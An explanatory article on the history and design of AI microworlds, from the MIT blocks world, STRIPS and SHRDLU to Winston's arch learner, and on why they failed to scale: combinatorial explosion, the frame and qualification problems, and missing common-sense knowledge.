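# Microworlds and simplified ontologies in the history and design of AI systems

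## What a microworld is and where the idea came from

The best-known microworld in artificial intelligence (AI) is a table with some blocks on it. The blocks differ in shape, size and colour, and a robot arm, real or simulated, can pick them up, move them and stack them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with several versions of this "blocks world" in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Turtle’s Long Slow Trip*, Seymour Papert (2002) described a typical task, which is to put the small red block on top of the big blue block. The robot may have to work out that the only small red block is at the bottom of a pile, take the other blocks off it, and then clear the top of the blue one. Nothing from outside disturbs the blocks, because this world contains nothing beyond the table, as Evan Donahue (2021) wrote in *Android Linguistics*, a dissertation on the history of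 AI.

A microworld is a deliberately simplified, self-contained domain, such as a table with blocks on it, in which people build, train or test an AI program. Every microworld comes with an ontology, which is the list of kinds of things, properties and relations that a system can represent. For the table, the list might include blocks, pyramids and a box, their colours and sizes, and the relation "rests on". The system cannot represent anything that is not on the list. If dampness is missing, for example, a table with damp blocks gets the same description as an otherwise identical table with dry ones. Leaving out such details greatly reduces the number of different descriptions the system has to handle. With three blocks and an ontology that records only what rests on what, every possible state of the table falls under one of 13 descriptions: one with all the blocks side by side, six with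 a stacked pair and a single block, and six with a tower of three.

Three more terms apply to systems with a goal. Suppose a warehouse uses software to assign work to the people who stack its boxes. The objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize or minimize, here the number of boxes stacked per hour. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they care about. The warehouse's owners want to serve their customers well, and they use boxes per hour as a proxy for that. An unmodelled variable is something that matters to people or to outcomes but is missing from the system's ontology or objective, such as the condition of a stacker's back.

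### The MIT documents of 1970 and 1971

Papert, a mathematician who directed the MIT AI Laboratory jointly with Marvin Minsky, recalled first encountering the word "microworld" in their conversations of the mid-1960s. As he told it, the laboratory could either build a robot that faced the full complexity of a child's surroundings and, like a baby, coped very badly at first, or design a simpler world that a robot could master early on. The blocks world came from the second approach. Papert also remembered an interest in ethology, the study of animal behaviour. A walker trying to find a wildflower again may confuse one barn or clump of pines with another, but a bee does not, because its eyes do not pick out barns and pines at all.

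Donahue names a 1971 progress report as one of the earliest printed uses of the word in this sense. Minsky and Papert (1970) had used it a year earlier in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the US Department of Defense's research agency. Much of the proposal's text reappeared in the 1971 report.

They began with a complaint about the state of the field. Programs already did well by human standards on "toy" problems, meaning puzzles, games and other tasks that hardly touch the rest of reality, but they hardly came near a small child on tasks that required some understanding of space, time, economics or what people want. Programs that proved theorems had a similar weakness. They performed presentably on a small, carefully chosen body of facts, but as researchers relaxed the restrictions, the computation grew exponentially until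 the programs were useless.

In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) set out two possible remedies. The "power" strategy was to look for faster machines and better general methods of search and deduction. The "knowledge" strategy was to look for better ways to express, recognise and use particular kinds of knowledge. They admitted that the contrast was a caricature, but they favoured the knowledge strategy, and they thought "micro-worlds" (their spelling) were one form in which a machine should hold knowledge.

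### The engineer's fairy tale

They explained the idea through an engineer analysing a physical system. He begins with what they called a fairy tale, in which the parts are perfectly rigid, there is no friction, and the forces obey Hooke's law, so a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches. He solves the equations and finds that at one frequency the system offers infinite resistance to disturbance, which is absurd.

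The engineer keeps the absurd result because he knows from experience that it points to a resonance in the real system at or near that frequency. He then makes a second model with damping (the loss of energy through friction and the like) and coupling between the parts, and studies it only near the suspect frequency. He knows that this model still treats the parts as rigid and is probably very bad at frequencies far away, but he has reason to think that this does no harm in the band he is studying. He may now find two finite resonances, close together and opposite in phase, which explain the infinity in the first model. The 1971 version names the two models ULTRASIMPLE and LINEAR, and the engineer may add others, such as NONLINEAR or INELASTIC, if he needs finer detail.

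Minsky and Papert gave no equations, but a textbook case shows the mechanism. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, and push it back and forth with a force of strength F at angular frequency ω. Without friction, the size of the swing is

F / |k − mω²|

which becomes infinite when ω = √(k/m). (The infinity here is in the response and not in the resistance, but the reasoning is the same.) With friction proportional to speed, and a constant c for its strength, the size of the swing is

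F / √((k − mω²)² + c²ω²)

which is finite at every frequency. Let m be 1 kilogram, k 100 newtons per metre, F 1 newton and c 0.5 kilograms per second. At 2 radians per second both formulas give 1.04 centimetres, and leaving out friction changes the answer by less than a hundredth of one per cent. At 10 radians per second the frictionless formula gives infinity and the other gives 20 centimetres. The awkward case is in between. At 9.9 radians per second the frictionless formula gives 50 centimetres where the other gives 19. That is wrong by a factor of more than two and a half, and it looks like a perfectly ordinary answer.

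The engineer therefore depends on knowledge that neither model contains. Minsky and Papert distinguished the knowledge in a finished proof from the knowledge used to find it, and both from the knowledge needed to understand the result and use it for other purposes. Knowing what an infinity in a frictionless model means, and which model to try next, belongs to this last kind. They thought the theorem-proving programs of the day made little provision for it.

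The 1970 proposal then said that each such model describes a "fairyland" where things are so simple that "almost every statement about them would be literally false" if made about the real world. People still depend on these models in technical work and everyday thinking. The proposal also held that whether a rule of thumb is true matters less than whether it is fruitful. A machine that could only reject simplifications for being false would achieve little.

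"Micro-world" in this passage means a set of assumptions in an engineer's head, while the blocks world is a place for a program to work in. Papert confirmed in 2002 that the mental sense was the main one in the early years. On a simulated table the two senses coincide, because the program's internal description can list everything that exists there. An engineer's model never describes a real machine that completely, so the engineer needs to know where it fails.

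### Many small worlds, and the risk of being misled

Minsky and Papert planned to put a large part of the laboratory's effort into a collection of microworlds, and "ultimately to learn how to knit them together". No single one was supposed to amount to intelligence. Each was to be a small but complete problem-solving system, organised so that programmers and other programs could follow how it worked. A crude solution from a small system could then serve as a plan for a more sophisticated one, much as the engineer used his first model to decide where to look with his second. Two microworlds were under way: the blocks world, where Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU carried out typed English commands, and the world of children's stories, on which Eugene Charniak, a graduate student, was working.

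The stories show how much harder the job becomes when the subject is people. In one fable that Minsky and Papert discussed, a fox praises a crow's voice and asks it to sing, and the crow drops the meat it was holding. To judge whether the fox thought the crow had a lovely voice, a program needs what they called a micro-theory of flattery, covering when to expect it, what forms it takes and what results from it. That theory depends on the idea that someone can say a thing for a purpose other than to inform, which requires some concept of purpose. The program also needs plain facts, such as that crows do not sing beautifully. Minsky and Papert began to list what a program would have to know for another short story, about a child who bargains for a ball, and the list included time, space, owning, liking, eating, pretending, moods and much more.

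They granted that such a list seems endless at first, but argued that it is only large. They were convinced that the equivalent of less than a million statements could orient a powerful intelligence well to the real world, though assembling them would take many years of labour. This view assumed that the collection would be no larger than that and that its parts could be joined, and finishing a blocks world could not confirm or refute either assumption.

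Donahue reads the plan as a progression in which a program would move from simple microworlds to more complex ones until it could leave the simulation and deal with reality. The 1971 wording better fits a larger system that would hold many simplified models and use whichever one suited the problem, so that none of them would have to grow into a copy of the world. On this reading, most of the difficulty lies in selecting a model, noticing when it has stopped working, and deciding which of its conclusions to keep.

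Minsky and Papert knew this. They wanted to use the predictive power of the small models "without being misled by their incompatibility with literal truth", and they called the use of such schematic knowledge a central problem of AI. (The 1970 text had "overcome" instead of "misled".) The proposal also includes a warning that its sample conversation with SHRDLU showed off the program's virtues in one situation and used up most of the program's vocabulary, and that SHRDLU would not do as well if the human operator changed the subject. It could not even discuss how the faces and edges of a block relate to each other.

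### Idealisation in physics, and models that act

Physicists have always worked with frictionless planes and point masses, and the engineer's story comes directly from that practice. Papert drew the parallel with microworlds from the student's point of view. Beginners in Newtonian mechanics easily accept that an object would move for ever without friction, but they find it hard to reason only from what is in the formal system. Working in a microworld takes the same discipline, so leaving things out cannot be a fault in itself.

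The physicist has some protection, however, because he usually knows what he left out and can add it back as an extra term, as with the friction above. His model also produces a number, which a person can read and doubt before anything happens. When a system uses the model to act, the output is a movement, a payment or a refusal that changes the world.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, discusses an extreme case from 1960, when an American early-warning system mistook radar echoes from the rising moon for a missile attack. Smith asked whether a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the false alarm. There is little reason to think so, because such a proof compares a program with a description that its designers wrote, and they had not allowed for the moon. Smith accepted that designers must simplify.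 In a passage quoted by Peter Ladkin, he writes that "Models have to ignore things" and holds that every act of categorisation does some violence to its subject. He worried about speed, because people had time to doubt the 1960 alarm, but in the systems that planners were proposing by 1985, computers would make launch decisions within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Automation of this kind removes the step where Minsky and Papert's engineer looks at his result and sees that it is ridiculous. He was also lucky that his error produced infinity, which nobody would mistake for a measurement. A controller that used the frictionless formula at 9.9 radians per second would calculate a swing of 50 centimetres, and nothing in the calculation would show that the figure was wrong. A work schedule that ignores sore backs also contains no infinity to reveal the omission.

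### Microworlds for children

Papert also took the word into education, where it has a different meaning. The standard example in *Microworlds* (Papert, 1987) is the turtle of the Logo programming language, a small object on a screen that moves and draws when a child types commands. FORWARD 50 draws a line 50 units long, RIGHT 90 turns the turtle through a right angle, and repeating "forward a little, right a little" many times makes a circle. Papert called this "a little slice of reality", strictly limited and safe to explore because mistakes in it have no consequences. He described a six-year-old girl who slowed some moving shapes down until, at speed 0, they stopped. She set the speed to 10 and then back to 0, stared at the screen for a long time and ran to fetch her friends. He believed she had discovered zero, that standing still is also a way of moving, though he admitted that he could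 not be sure what was in her mind. A microworld of this kind need not copy anything real. Papert kept the word "simulation" for those that do, such as one with a turtle that obeys Newton's laws. The learner is a child who already lives in the larger world, whereas a program in the blocks world has nothing beyond the table.

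## How a program works inside the blocks world

A program that stacks blocks works on a description of the table, which it keeps in memory and updates after every move. In the version most textbooks use, the objects are some blocks, a table and one hand, and the program can represent only what five relations express about them. The relation on(C, A) means that block C rests directly on block A, ontable(A) means that A rests on the table, and clear(C) means that nothing rests on C. For the hand, holding(C) means that it is holding C, and handempty means that it is holding nothing.

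A state of the world is then a list of facts. If C sits on A, and B stands by itself, the list is

on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty

A goal is a shorter list of facts that omits anything the user does not care about. To ask for A on top of B and B on top of C, the user writes on(A, B), on(B, C). Any state that contains both facts satisfies the goal.

### Writing down an action

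The notation that most later planners copied comes from a program at the Stanford Research Institute, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, presented as a new approach to problem solving by theorem proving. An action in this notation has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the hand can do it, and two lists of effects. The delete list contains the facts that stop being true, and the add list contains the facts that become true. Taking block x off block y looks like this:

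UNSTACK(x, y)

- Preconditions: on(x, y), clear(x), handempty
- Delete: on(x, y), clear(x), handempty
- Add: holding(x), clear(y)

To work out what the action does, the program removes the delete list from the current state and puts in the add list:

new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

Applied to C and A in the state above, this gives

ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(A), holding(C)

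By convention, a block in the hand does not count as clear, so that the program never tries to stack something on it. B has not moved, and the action did not need a line to record that. In STRIPS, anything not on the two lists stays the same. This avoids one form of the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The other three actions, PICKUP, PUTDOWN and STACK, follow the same pattern.

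A simple planner works backwards from the goal. To get A onto B, it looks for an action with on(A, B) on its add list and finds STACK(A, B), which requires the hand to be holding A. PICKUP(A) would achieve that, but it requires A to be clear. UNSTACK(C, A) would clear A, and the preconditions for UNSTACK(C, A) already hold. The planner can now carry out the actions in order: take C off A, put C down to free the hand, pick up A and stack it on B.

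### The Sussman anomaly

This method has difficulty with a problem that involves only three blocks. Planning researchers call it the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, an MIT student whose program HACKER wrote and debugged its own plans. As in the state described above, C starts on A, and B is alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Suppose the planner begins with A on B. It moves C to the table and A onto B, as before. It cannot now put B on C without taking A off again, which undoes the goal it has just reached. Beginning with B on C is no better. Both blocks are clear, so B can go straight onto C, but A is then at the bottom of a pile of three and the planner has to dismantle the pile to reach it. A planner that keeps going back to repair the damage does finish, at a cost. Counting each lift and placement as one move, the plans are:

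| Approach | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first, then repair | C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 5 |
| B on C first, then repair | B to C, B to table, C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 7 |
| Both goals together | C to table, B to C, A to B | 3 |

No plan can be shorter than three moves, because every block starts in the wrong place. The three-move plan begins work on "A on B" by clearing A, breaks off to put B on C, and then returns to A. A planner that finishes one goal before it looks at the other never considers this order. Planners of the mid-1970s, such as Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, dealt with the difficulty by leaving the order of the steps open until a conflict forced a choice. (Researchers now also set block-stacking problems to language models.)

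### How fast the world grows

The 13 arrangements of three blocks become 22 if the hand may be holding one of them. To count the arrangements of n blocks in k stacks, put the blocks in a row, which can happen in n! ways, and cut the row into k pieces, for which there are C(n − 1, k − 1) choices of where to cut. The order of the stacks on the table does not matter, so divide by k!. The total is the sum over every possible number of stacks:

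N(n) = Σ (n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), for k = 1 to n

Three blocks again have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501 and ten have 58,941,091. Twenty blocks have about 3.3 × 10²⁰, and a computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would need more than ten thousand years to check them all. Adding properties to the ontology increases the number of possible descriptions further. If each of ten blocks can also be damp or dry, the number rises from 59 million to 60 billion.

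Finding a reasonably short plan is easy even when there are many blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992, so no known method stays fast on every large case. To find a reasonably short plan, a program can move to the table every block that is not already in its final position, then build the towers from the bottom up. Each misplaced block moves at most twice, and any plan has to move it at least once, so the result is never more than twice the minimum length. On Sussman's problem, this method immediately produces the three-move plan.

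That supports Minsky and Papert's preference for specific knowledge over faster general search. But the rule works only because the imaginary table always has room for another block, and it wouldn't help much with rearranging a full shelf.

### One command in SHRDLU

SHRDLU combined planning of this kind with English. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, reported that it had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to analyse and respond to a sentence. The table, hand, box and toys appeared on a display screen, with no physical robot, and the program held their sizes, shapes, colours and positions in a database. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, printed some of the database entries in a readable form: (IS B1 BLOCK), (COLOR-OF B1 RED), (SUPPORT B1 B2).

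In the sample dialogue, the operator types a sentence that begins "will you please" and asks for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The sentence has the grammar of a question, but SHRDLU treats it as a command. The parser reads from left to right and looks for units that carry meaning. "Both of the red blocks" is a noun group, which describes objects, while the clause describes an action. The words "and" and "or" interrupt the normal reading and start a special routine for joined phrases. As soon as the parser has a noun group, it can pass it to a routine that checks whether the phrase makes sense, so the program can abandon a bad reading early.

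The program could use the state of the table to resolve grammatical ambiguity. A later command, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", could mean to put the pyramid that is on the block into the box, or to put the pyramid onto the block that is in the box. No blue pyramid was on a block at that moment, so only the second reading made sense.

To find "the red blocks", SHRDLU searches its database for everything that is a block and is red, and finds two. It has no basic category for cubes, so it represents "a green cube" as a green block whose three dimensions are equal. Because the operator said "a" and not "the", the program does not settle on a particular cube at this stage. Winograd thought an early choice might be a bad one, since the robot could pick a block that was out of reach or holding up a tower. The program instead passes the description to the planning routine, which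 chooses a cube, favoring whichever is easiest to use. In the dialogue it chose a green cube with nothing on top. It did not look for a pyramid, because it tries the phrase after "or" only if the one before it leads to failure.

SHRDLU could not always tell which object a phrase beginning with "the" referred to. When the operator typed "grasp the pyramid" near the start, the program replied that it did not understand which pyramid the operator meant, since the scene contained three. Soon afterwards it could interpret "the pyramid" because one of its own answers had just mentioned a pyramid.

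### Planning, moving and answering "why"

Winograd wrote SHRDLU's knowledge of actions as procedures in a version of PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt had designed and that Winograd, Sussman and Charniak partly implemented. The procedure for grasping an object first checks that the object is one the hand can pick up, and ends successfully if the hand is already holding it. If the hand is holding something else, the procedure calls another procedure to get rid of that object. It then clears the top of the object to be grasped, moves the hand over it and grasps it.

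One of the red blocks, a small cube, had a green pyramid on it. To stack up the blocks, SHRDLU had to put this cube on the green cube. That required grasping the red cube, which required clearing its top, which required getting rid of the pyramid. Getting rid of something means putting it on the table, or on anything else if the table has no room. Each step calls the next until the program reaches coordinates for the hand. SHRDLU plans the entire action before the hand moves. If it finds that a later step needs the space where it planned to put an object, it backs up and tries somewhere else.

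The movements use three elementary commands: move the hand to a point, grasp and let go. Grasping means switching on an imaginary magnet above the centre of the object. SHRDLU put the large red block on the table, a large green cube on top of it and the small red cube on top of that. This order avoids Sussman's problem, but SHRDLU did not have to discover it because Winograd's procedure for building a stack puts the objects in order of size.

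As SHRDLU works, it stores its larger steps as events. Each event has a start time, an end time and a reason, which is the name of the event it was meant to serve. The operator later asks when the robot picked up the green pyramid, and then keeps asking why. SHRDLU replies that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, which it did to clean off the red cube. It cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green cube, and it did that to stack up the three blocks. SHRDLU finds each answer by following the stored reason one step up. At the top is a special symbol, which it prints as BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO.

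SHRDLU's answers explain its own behaviour accurately, because the reasons it gives are the same goals that made the hand move. By contrast, ELIZA, a well-known program of the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the patient's words, and Winograd complained that its replies were often silly because the program did not deal with their content. SHRDLU's explanations still go no further than the operator's request, since nothing in its database could explain why a person would want a stack of blocks.

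### The word "own"

In the 1973 version of the dialogue, the operator tells SHRDLU that the blue pyramid is "mine", then that he owns blocks that are not red but nothing that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU replies each time that it understands. When the operator asks whether he owns the box, it answers no, and when he asks whether he owns anything in the box, it names the blue block and the blue pyramid.

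Both answers follow from what the operator said. The program stores the remark about the pyramid as a fact in its database. It turns the remark about blocks that are not red into a procedure, which shows that the operator owns something by showing that it is a block and is not red. It turns the remark that the operator owns nothing that supports a pyramid into a second procedure, which ends the search with a no whenever the object supports a pyramid. The box supports whatever it contains, including the blue pyramid, so the answer for the box is no. The operator owns the blue block because it is a block and is not red, and owns the blue pyramid because that fact is stored in the database.

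The 1971 report contains almost the same exchange, but about liking instead of owning. The operator calls the blue pyramid "nice" and says which blocks he likes. When he asks whether he himself likes anything in the box, SHRDLU names the same two objects, even though liking something is very different from owning it. Winograd explained that he had chosen liking as "an arbitrary relation" about which the system knew only what the operator told it. Calling something "nice" meant only that the speaker liked it.

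In SHRDLU, the word "own" affects only the answers to questions about owning. In ordinary life, if a pyramid is mine, other people need my permission to take it, I can lend or sell it, and someone who breaks it may owe me something. None of this exists in SHRDLU. Its grasping procedure checks whether the hand can pick up an object but not who owns it, and the program has no action for lending or selling. Some other labels do have wider effects. When the operator asks whether the table can pick up blocks, SHRDLU answers no, because picking up requires something animate and the dictionary marks "table" as inanimate.

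A programmer could add a rule that makes the program ask permission before its hand moves somebody's property. That would attach one duty to the word "property", and each further right or duty would need more code. Most would also require other people in the simulated world, since a right to keep others away from the blocks has little use when nobody else can reach them.

Winograd did not claim to have modelled ownership. In 1971 he wrote that he had deliberately given little emphasis to statements of new information, because a program should treat a new statement as a problem to solve, relating it to the information it already has rather than just storing it. In 1973 he noted that SHRDLU accepted information about owning "at face value" but checked claims about location. For example, when the operator says that there were five blocks to the left of the box, the program replies that there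 were only four and lists them. A reader cannot tell from the printed dialogue alone that SHRDLU can check one kind of statement and not the other, and Winograd warned that the surface of a program's output can be deceptive.

### Learning what an arch is

Winograd built SHRDLU's categories into it, whereas Patrick Winston wrote a program that learned new ones. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* (1970), he taught it to recognise simple structures such as an arch.

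The teacher gives the program a drawing of two upright bricks with a third lying across them, and labels it an arch. The program turns the drawing into a network of objects and relations, which becomes its first model. This model doesn't yet mark which parts of the network are essential. The teacher then shows the program near misses, which are structures that fail to be arches for one main reason. In one, the third brick is lying on the ground. The program compares this structure's network with its model, finds that the support relation is missing, and changes the model to say that the uprights must support the top. In another, the uprights touch, and the program adds that they must not. The teacher also shows it an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the program replaces "brick" with a wider class that includes wedges.

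A near miss is useful because it differs from an arch in only one way. If a structure differs in several ways, the program has to guess which one disqualified it. The program therefore relies partly on the teacher to choose and order the examples carefully.

Winston also had to supply, in advance, routines for turning a drawing into a description and for matching one description with another. He had to supply a vocabulary of relations, such as supporting, touching and being to the left of, and a hierarchy of shapes in which brick and wedge were both kinds of something more general. The program could learn which of these relations defined an arch, but it could not invent new ones. If Winston had left out touching, the near miss with the uprights pressed together might have had the same description as a proper arch, and the program would have found no difference to learn from.

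### What these programs take for granted

All this machinery relies on the closed-world assumption, the rule that a program treats a statement as false if it is neither recorded nor derivable as true. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the rule in 1978, but SHRDLU was already using it. The program records that a block has a clear top exactly when it has no record of anything resting on the block. It shows that something supports no pyramids by searching for a pyramid on it and finding none. Winograd explained that "every" meant "every one I know about" to the robot, and called this a convenience that he would change when the system grew.

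The rule that anything not listed is false is sensible for an airline's timetable but dangerous for a medical record, where a blank under "allergies" may mean that nobody asked. SHRDLU did not apply the rule to everything. When the operator asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the scene contained no example, and the program answered that it did not know. It then tried to stack two pyramids and failed.

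A program can safely treat a missing record as a no only if its records are complete. Winograd imagined that SHRDLU had an eye, so he started each dialogue with the shape, size, colour and location of every object already in the database. This imaginary eye never missed an object. If a real camera had missed a small pyramid, the program would have treated the block under it as clear.

The effects of every action are also certain. After STRIPS applies UNSTACK, the block is in the hand, and the notation above has no way to express that the block might slip. SHRDLU's magnet never drops anything either. Objects in SHRDLU's world cannot rotate, so they stay lined up with the edges of the scene.

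Winograd wrote that the only events in SHRDLU's world were the robot moving its hand and handling objects. Because nothing else could move a block, a plan could not go out of date while the program was working on it. The database also stayed correct, because the program made every change and could record each one.

New words in SHRDLU had to be built from the categories it already had. An operator could define a "steeple" as a stack that contains two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU would then report that there were none and build one. A programmer could add the colour mauve with a couple of new facts. Some of the existing relations were crude, however. An object rests on whatever is directly below its centre of gravity, so it can have only one support. Winograd called this an extreme simplification and pointed out that it fails for a simple bridge. It also fails for Winston's arch,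 because the centre of the top brick is above the gap between the uprights. SHRDLU's hand could not let go of an object that had no support, so the program could not have built the arch that Winston's program, in the same laboratory, had learned to recognise.

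## Why success in microworlds did not carry over to the world

Minsky and Papert hoped that many small worlds, joined together, would let a program deal with ordinary situations. By the mid-1970s this was not happening. No successor to SHRDLU could talk about a kitchen or a shop the way SHRDLU had talked about blocks, and Winograd had given up on its methods. People have variously blamed the failure on the number of combinations a program has to search, the difficulty of stating what actions do and require, a shortage of everyday knowledge, and the idea of a microworld itself. The remedy depends on the explanation. Better search helps with combinations, and more facts help with a shortage of knowledge, but neither helps much if a microworld was never a small piece of the world.

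### Too many combinations

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also includes comments by other scientists. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two. Work on the bridge consisted mainly of building robots, such as a hand that stacks toy blocks, that imitate human abilities without doing any useful job. Lighthill found respectable progress in the first two areas but reported a widespread feeling that the bridge had disappointed.

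James Lighthill thought one general cause of the disappointments in AI was the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to group the items in it grows much faster, so methods that work on a small store stop working on a large one. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, reprints the passage where he explains this.

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of available actions and the length of the task. With three blocks on a table, there are at most six possible moves at any point, and so at most 6³ = 216 plans of three moves. In a kitchen where a person could do any of 200 things at each moment, there are 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible sequences for a ten-step task such as making tea. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than three million years. A computer a thousand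 times faster could check plans only one step longer in the same time.

The report badly damaged AI in Britain. The academic establishment, including the funding council, lost confidence in the field for almost a decade, and the next attempt to start a major programme came in September 1982.

John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He thought the harder problem was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program, and Lighthill's categories had no place for research on that. McCarthy also complained that much work in AI suffered from what he called the "look ma,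 no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact, often with no coherent account of how the program works.

Games provide a test of the two views. McCarthy lost a £250 bet, mentioned in his review, that chess programs would get well beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. But an IBM machine beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2016 a program from the company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, by four games to one. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, compared with 59 million arrangements for ten blocks. Yet Go turned out to be easier for a machine than clearing a table, so the number of combinations is not the whole obstacle. Go was easier because it is itself a microworld. Its rules are complete, both players can see every stone, and nothing enters the board from outside. This does not refute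 Lighthill, since his complaint concerned large stores of knowledge and Go does not require one. It does suggest that a program can overcome the combinatorial explosion and still be unable to work outside a microworld.

### What an action leaves alone, and what it needs

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had already run into the problem of representation in their 1969 paper "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence". They wanted to prove in formal logic that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Nobody would need to be told this, but a logical proof can use only what its premises contain, and the original premises did not rule out that looking up a number could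 make a person lose the telephone.

The frame problem is the difficulty of representing what actions leave unchanged. A system that represents m facts that can change and n actions may need as many as m × n statements about what each action does not change. With 1,000 facts and 100 actions, that means up to 100,000 statements.

The rule in STRIPS that everything off the two lists stays the same is one way out. In 1991 Raymond Reiter, who had named the closed-world assumption, published a version for formal logic. For each fact F, the programmer writes a single rule:

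F is true after an action ⇔ the action makes F true, or F was already true and the action does not make F false

A thousand facts now need a thousand rules, and each rule works only if the programmer can list everything that would make its fact true or false. This is easy for blocks on a table. In a house, however, carrying a tray into the next room also moves the cup on it, the tea in the cup and the spoon in the tea. The rule for "the spoon is in the kitchen" therefore has to cover every action that moves anything the spoon might be in or on.

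Replacing the list with a general instruction to assume as little change as possible is also harder than it looks. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed this in 1987 with an example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. The instruction allows the expected ending, in which the man dies, but it also allows one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the man lives, because this too involves just one unexplained change. Logicians have since solved this problem in several ways, and the technical frame problem now has good solutions for domains where somebody can write down the causes. Philosophers often use the name for the wider problem of how anyone decides which facts are worth checking after an action without first going through them all, and Reiter's rule does not help with that.

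The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to succeed. McCarthy's example, from a 1980 paper, was crossing a river in a rowing boat. A first attempt at a rule might say that if the boat is at the bank and a person gets in and rows, the person reaches the other side. But the boat must also have oars and rowlocks, the oars must fit the rowlocks, and none of them may be broken. However long the list gets, somebody can think of another requirement. The UNSTACK action from the blocks world needs only three preconditions because nothing else in that world can go wrong.

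Many conditions that rarely fail can together make a plan unreliable. Suppose each action in a plan depends on 100 unlisted conditions, each of which independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. One action then succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. A plan of 20 such actions succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. In a microworld without these conditions, the same plan works every time, so testing there cannot reveal the problem.

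McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning called circumscription, in which a program assumes that nothing will prevent a boat from crossing a river except the obstacles that follow from the known facts. People assume much the same when they step into a boat. The program can withdraw its conclusion if it learns of a leak, but it needs some way to learn of the leak and an ontology that includes leaks.

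Engineers can also change the environment so that the missing conditions rarely matter. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems as a success for conventional engineering over AI. McCarthy answered that such a system has radio signals to fix the aircraft's position and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, the system would have to find the strip, tell it apart from the roads by sight, and cope with potholes, mud and cows. Airport staff keep cows off the runway, so the landing program doesn't have to account for them.

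### The nickel in the piggy bank

Eugene Charniak, the MIT student who worked on children's stories, discovered that programs lacked everyday knowledge through a four-sentence story, which Donahue discusses at length. In the story, a girl named Janet needs money. She gets her piggy bank and shakes it, and finally a nickel comes out.

The story does not mention the nickel coming out of the piggy bank. Charniak reported that many readers are surprised by this and have to go back and check, because they have filled in the missing event themselves. He tried to write down what they would have to know to do so. Piggy banks come in many shapes, preferably a pig, and are usually bigger than a doorknob and smaller than a bread box. Children keep money in them. To get the money out, you shake the bank, and holding it upside down helps. If it makes no sound, it is probably empty. You keep shaking until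 you have enough money or the rattling stops, and the person shaking ends up with the money unless the story indicates otherwise.

These facts are all simple, but almost every one is qualified by "usually" or "generally", and each depends on others that are not on the list. How much money is "enough" depends on what Janet wants to buy. The rule about sound holds for coins but not for banknotes. Charniak could not tell when the list was finished, because that depended on what someone might ask, and he wondered how far beyond the story the questions could go. A reader can reasonably ask what you would do if you were one of the children. In another of his examples, a boy called Jack must buy a new suit. This is an obligation, and a description of where objects are does not include obligations.

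Charniak disagreed with colleagues who thought a program was smart only if it did its job without knowing very much. He also doubted that a program could learn the missing facts by reading the story, since the story did not state them.

Another of his stories became a standard example for critics. As Dreyfus (1998) tells it in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Penny and Janet go to a store to buy presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is the one Jack already owns. A programmer might add a rule that people do not want two of the same thing. The rule is false for marbles, cookies and dollar bills, and those exceptions have exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles.

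According to Dreyfus, Minsky once estimated that common sense might take about 100,000 facts, but a generation later Minsky was calling AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

Some programs did improve dramatically when people gave them more knowledge. DENDRAL, developed at Stanford by Edward Feigenbaum and others, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass spectrometer readings. Its reasoning was fairly simple, but it contained a large amount of chemistry and dealt with real data. Dreyfus accepts that DENDRAL and similar expert systems worked, and attributes their success to their narrow subjects, which did not require common sense. That is a fair description, but it also means that a small world can carry over when the real task is nearly as closed as the model, as it was for chemists who needed only a molecular structure.

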